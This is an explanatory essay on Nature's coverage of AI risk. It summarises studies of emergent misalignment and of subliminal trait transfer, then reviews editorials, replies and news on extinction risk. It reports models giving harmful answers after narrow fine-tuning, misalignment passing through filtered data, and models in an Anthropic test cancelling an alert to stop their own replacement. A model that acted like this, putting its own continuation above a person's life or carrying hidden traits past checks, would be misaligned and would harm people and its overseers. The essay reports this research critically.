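Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas that the training data do not cover. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without disclosing it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar test tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised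 Nazi ideology or recommended illegal acts.

The main test used eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

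They ran three control experiments to find the cause:

- They trained a model on secure code, to check whether fine-tuning on code was enough.
- They trained a model to comply with harmful requests, to check whether the insecure code had simply removed its safeguards.
- They used the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for example for teaching purposes.

None of these produced similar misalignment. The third is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the reason for writing it. The team hypothesizes that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. An assistant behaves badly if it secretly gives a beginner unsafe code, but not if a teacher asked for it.

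The effect was stronger in more capable models. It reached about 50% in GPT-4.1 and was much weaker in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and in its base version. The base version had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training cannot be the only cause. The base model answered every question with code, so the team had to place the questions inside a programming task, which made it harder to tell misaligned answers from insecure code.

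Stopping training early does not look like an easy fix. Betley and colleagues tested the Qwen assistant every 10 training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their misalignment scores after about 40 steps, and both misalignment and coding performance kept changing after that. Other teams whose work they review had more success. One found that an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active after training on insecure code, and that a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment. That team also found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to cause misalignment.

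The 20% figure applies to eight questions that the researchers selected, and another LLM graded the answers. Rates varied with the format of the question and rose when the model had to answer in a format that resembled code. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often ordinary human-written data would have this effect. The controls are still strong evidence that narrow training can cause broad changes, which a developer who tested only the model's coding would miss.

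### Subliminal learning

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers, with the instruction removed, and it too became misaligned. One possible explanation was that the dataset contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the effect persists when such numbers are removed.

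Their experiments use distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the simplest version, both began as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the teacher a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue number sequences. They collected 30,000 responses, removed any that broke the required format, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The team calls this transfer from teacher to student subliminal learning.

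Misalignment passed between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They had it generate numbers and banned 34 of them, including 666 and 911. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team removed the 56% that were wrong or looked misaligned. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, some of which endorsed eliminating humanity.

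The effect depends on the two models having the same or closely matched starting points. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass on a preference to Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI built them from the same initial model. This pattern is good evidence against a hidden message about owls in the numbers, since another capable model should learn from such a message too. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training it on them, had no effect.

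Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. In a simple case, suppose that training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. Its outputs then change by about J*d*, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student with the same initial parameters takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step points in the direction JᵀJ*d*, and its inner product with the teacher's change is

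d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on, unless the product is zero. If the student has different initial parameters, its J is different and the argument no longer works.

The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas the students in the main experiments went through their data ten times. The researchers do not know why preferences for some animals failed to transfer in some models, which complex traits can spread this way, or whether later training can remove them. But the finding exposes a limit of checking synthetic data, the remedy that Yi and colleagues proposed for model collapse. A verifier can reject bad examples, but in these experiments the examples that passed still carried the trait. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also track which models produced their training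 data.

### Preprints and publication dates

All three papers were public long before Nature published them.

| Paper | Preprint | Nature | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | May 2023 | 24 July 2024 | 14 months |
| Betley and colleagues | February 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 11 months |
| Cloud and colleagues | July 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 9 months |

The model-collapse preprint already contained the OPT-125m experiment. The Nature version redefined late collapse, dropping the idea that a model confuses separate groups in the data and adding that variance often falls. It did not resolve the main objection, and its main reference list does not include the accumulation results that Gerstgrasser and colleagues had posted in April 2024, three months before publication.

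Nature's version of the emergent-misalignment paper added tests during training and base-model experiments, and Nature published the referees' reports. But the original study had already passed peer review at the ICML conference in 2025. The main subliminal-learning results, including the owl experiment and the theorem, had appeared in the July 2025 preprint.

The papers in Nature mostly confirmed and extended work that specialists already knew. Cloud and colleagues had used the insecure-code dataset in a preprint six months before Nature published Betley and colleagues' paper on it. The delay also dated the results. Betley and colleagues call GPT-4.1 "the most recent", although OpenAI had released GPT-5 five months before the paper appeared in Nature.

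## What Nature's editorials and news reports say about AI risk

Two early Comments in Nature raised concerns that its editors have returned to ever since. In May 2015, in the issue that carried the "Deep learning" Review, the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged AI researchers to take a stand on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about future superintelligent machines were distracting researchers from the harm done by systems already in use, such as software that American courts used to predict who would reoffend.

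The editors at first took both kinds of concern seriously. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its mocking "Luddite award" to a group of AI sceptics that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Nature defended them in an editorial that April. Its summary in a Nature Asia contents list begins, "Concerns over AI are not simply fear-mongering." According to the longer excerpt in Symons's *Artificial concerns?*, the editors wrote that machines might improve themselves beyond human control, an extreme scenario that "cannot be discounted". They also warned about mass surveillance and permanent unemployment, and thought it misleading to treat every worry about AI as a worry about runaway machines.

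### The June 2023 editorial

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did scholars from other fields and the heads of AI companies.

Nature's editors responded in late June with "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They now used the word "fearmongering" against people warning about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. They ended by calling for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them".

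The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, reproduced the central passage on its website. In that passage, the editors made two claims about the damage that doomsday talk does.

One of the editors' arguments was that governments will race to develop AI before their rivals do if they believe it will be all-powerful. They said this suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They added that a race to build AI weapons was already under way and could cause a catastrophe of its own.

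The claim about competition is plausible, since a technology that sounds powerful enough to end humanity also sounds valuable to own. But a government that believes in the danger also has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023 to argue for an international panel on AI.

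The claim about regulation looks weaker now, because people who fear a catastrophe have mostly asked for more regulation than the companies want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a ban on AI models that exceed human capabilities.

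Some evidence also comes from a period when politicians talked less about extinction. Brookings (2025), an American think tank, observed that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, after focusing on safety at the conferences of 2023 and 2024. If doomsday talk had been holding back rules on present harms, this shift should have helped. Instead, by January 2026 Nature's editors were complaining that the US federal government was cancelling AI policy work and challenging state AI laws. A change of president explains much of that, so the evidence is weak, but it does not favour the editors' claim.

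They also claimed that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They quoted Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, who said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signers were academics who did not work for industry.

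Their reply refutes the idea that the statement was an industry ploy, but it only partly answers Kak. A machine-learning professor knows how a model works but may know nothing about how a welfare office will use it, and no list of experts included the people whom such systems wrongly flag for fraud.

### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly published a longer reply, *Nature and the Machines*, in July 2023. Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Price had been its academic director, so both had a professional interest in the subject. Price and Connelly (2023) argued that the editors were not justified in ruling out extinction from AI, but did not try to show that AI would cause it.

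Their argument starts from how institutions handle errors. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home someone with a failing heart is far worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts lean the other way and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In general, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of paying attention to it, then ignoring it makes sense only when

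p × L < C.

Price and Connelly proposed a probability of roughly one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. They based it on commercial aviation, where they assumed about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day. With eight billion lives at stake, even a one-in-ten-million probability gives an expected loss of 800 lives. The comparison is loose, since the airline accident rate is per flight and nobody can say what would count as one "flight" of AI.

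Price and Connelly also compared the editors to the NASA officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly concluded that decision-makers should listen to experts, especially when the advice is unwelcome. They argued that some of AI's leading scientists were giving a warning, and that Nature had no comparable expertise on the other side.

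Price and Connelly admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The shuttle engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas the AI scientists in 2023 were predicting the behaviour of machines that nobody had built.

The weaker point in their case is *C*. Their argument works easily if a false alarm does little harm, as with an unnecessary heart test. The editors complained that this alarm does a lot of harm, because it feeds an arms race and helps companies escape regulation. Price and Connelly did not examine either effect. They answered only that people can worry about two things at once. Individuals can, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget.

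Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. So the warnings do not seem to distract people from present harms, though the experiments did not test whether they make legislation on those harms less likely.

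### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan instead argued that present and future harms share some causes, so work on one often helps with the other.

One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. An American health-care program was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and its developers used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Brauner and Chan feared the same kind of failure in a system that could plan and persuade better than people. The misalignment papers that Nature published in 2026 support their concern, since a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers that its training data did not contain.

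The other cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly, with little accountability afterwards. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened users. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles to save effort and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that developers use
- independent audits of AI companies, backed by a standards body
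- human control of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social effects, much of it public and outside industry

Audits fit Brauner and Chan's argument best, because the same inspectors could look for racial bias and for attempts to evade human control. Monitoring computing power fits it less well. It would detect a company training a giant model, but the Dutch tax authority ruined people's finances without one. Brauner and Chan accepted that work on present risks sometimes differs from work on future ones. They showed that the editors had drawn too sharp a line between the two, though governments would still have to choose which rules to write first.

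### The editorial line since 2023

Nature gave its critics some space. In October 2023, a month before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, the journal printed Price and Connelly's one-page article *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023).

By late 2025, Nature's editors had changed their tone on extinction. *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) backed a Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate regulation between countries. The editorial listed inequality, crime and misinformation among the harms AI could cause, then mentioned that "some prominent researchers" argue that superintelligent AI could one day destroy humanity. The editors no longer called this argument fearmongering, though they did not endorse it.

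Nature's editors were still worried about competition, but now blamed it more on the companies than on the people giving warnings. They wrote that American AI companies had to police themselves while in "relentless competition", and that the United States had no national AI regulation. A world body would give governments a way to slow this competition, so it is a more practical answer than asking people to stop talking about doomsday.

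The editorial *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) followed in January. It counted at least 30 AI laws passed by countries in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, with 82 AI bills in US states in 2024 alone. Poorer countries had done relatively little. The article *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits* (2026), published in August, credited Europe's lawmakers with "a lot of the heavy lifting" on regulation.

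Many of Nature's other AI editorials in these years were about science itself. Nature Asia's *Volume 627 Number 8003* lists one from March 2024 on why scientists trust AI too much. According to Nature Asia's *Volume 643 Number 8070*, the editors suggested in July 2025 that technology companies might have to publish their research results, as drug companies do. As part of the same campaign, they demanded peer review of LLMs that September. In May 2026 they argued that AI agents had greatly sped up drug discovery but still needed people to set hypotheses, run experiments and catch invented results, according to Nature Asia's *Volume 653 Number 8115*.

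Between 2016 and 2026, Nature's editors went from defending people who feared runaway AI to criticizing them, and then to reporting their view without taking sides. The editors' practical priorities changed much less. They have consistently wanted governments to regulate AI because of the harm it could do to ordinary people, and since 2025 they have put more emphasis on international regulation.

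### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Employees had left AI companies with such warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed. A day earlier OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

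Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of Nature's 2015 Review, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano supported the warning. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

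These statements weaken the suspicion that extinction talk is a form of marketing, because Coxon gave up his job and Pachocki was asking his own industry to slow down, but they are not independent evidence that the danger is real. The science writer Philip Ball, a former Nature editor, remained sceptical. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, Ball (2026) argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He was expressing his own view, but his argument is close to the one Nature's editors made in 2023.

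The editorials in at least two issues that autumn were on other subjects. Nature Asia's *Volume 658 Number 8135*, from October, lists editorials on lab-grown brain tissue and on research during crises, and *Volume 659 Number 8142*, from late November, lists editorials on HIV prevention and on the COP31 climate conference. Nature publishes about a dozen issues in three months, so two are too few to show that the journal ignored the warnings. Its reporters did cover AI in both issues. The October issue had a story about AI agents flooding researchers with emails that proposed collaborations or asked for money, and the November issue had a feature on mathematicians who expect to hand most of their work to machines.

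### Features and Comments

Nature's reporters have taken the danger more seriously than its editors did in the 2023 editorial. In October 2025 the journal ran the news feature "AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder: how dangerous are LLMs really?" The summary in Nature Asia's *Volume 646 Number 8084* reports that tests have revealed deceptive and harmful behaviour in LLMs, and raises the question of what this means for research and policy.

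Anthropic had published an example that June. Its researchers had 16 models from several companies act as email assistants in imaginary firms. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and many of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they called the set-up contrived. The experiment is good evidence that models can make such a choice, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use, which matters more for the headline's question.

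In April 2026 the Nature reporter Elizabeth Gibney investigated the possibility of an AI doomsday in a feature headed "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" Three years earlier, the journal's editors had told people to stop talking about doomsday.

Two Comments from 2026 take different positions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and that the evidence is clear. In August, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) argued for dropping the subject and building "pro-worker" AI, meaning tools that add to people's expertise instead of replacing them.

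Both could be right, because whether AI has reached human-level intelligence is a factual question, while whether companies should aim for it depends on what AI is for. If Chen and colleagues are correct, Price and Connelly's 2023 remark that AGI "is not launching tomorrow" is out of date, and the argument about extinction has to concern either systems well beyond human level or the powers people give to AI systems. Dropping the term would also have a drawback, since a law like the one Sanders proposed needs some way to define which systems are too capable to build.

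### Whether the coverage changed scientists' minds

Nature surveyed about 1,600 researchers in 2023. It emailed scientists who had recently published papers and also invited readers of its newsletter, so the sample was not random. The questions were mostly about AI in research. Of those who answered, 69% worried that AI tools would make scientists rely on pattern recognition without understanding, and 68% worried that LLMs would spread misinformation. The results don't show where these researchers got their opinions or whether those opinions later changed.

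The wording of a survey question also strongly affects the result. One circulating figure is that 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. This measures how they rank their worries, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. When the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. The two results are compatible, but a newspaper could use the first to portray scientists as calm or the second to portray them as alarmed.

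Even if scientists' views had moved towards Nature's after June 2023, the scientists could have influenced the journal. The editors began by reporting that many AI researchers and ethicists they had spoken to were already frustrated with doomsday talk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that headlines can change the public's worries, at least briefly, but they did not test scientists or Nature's articles. To measure the journal's own effect, someone would have to show an editorial to a random half of a group of researchers and compare their views with the other half's.
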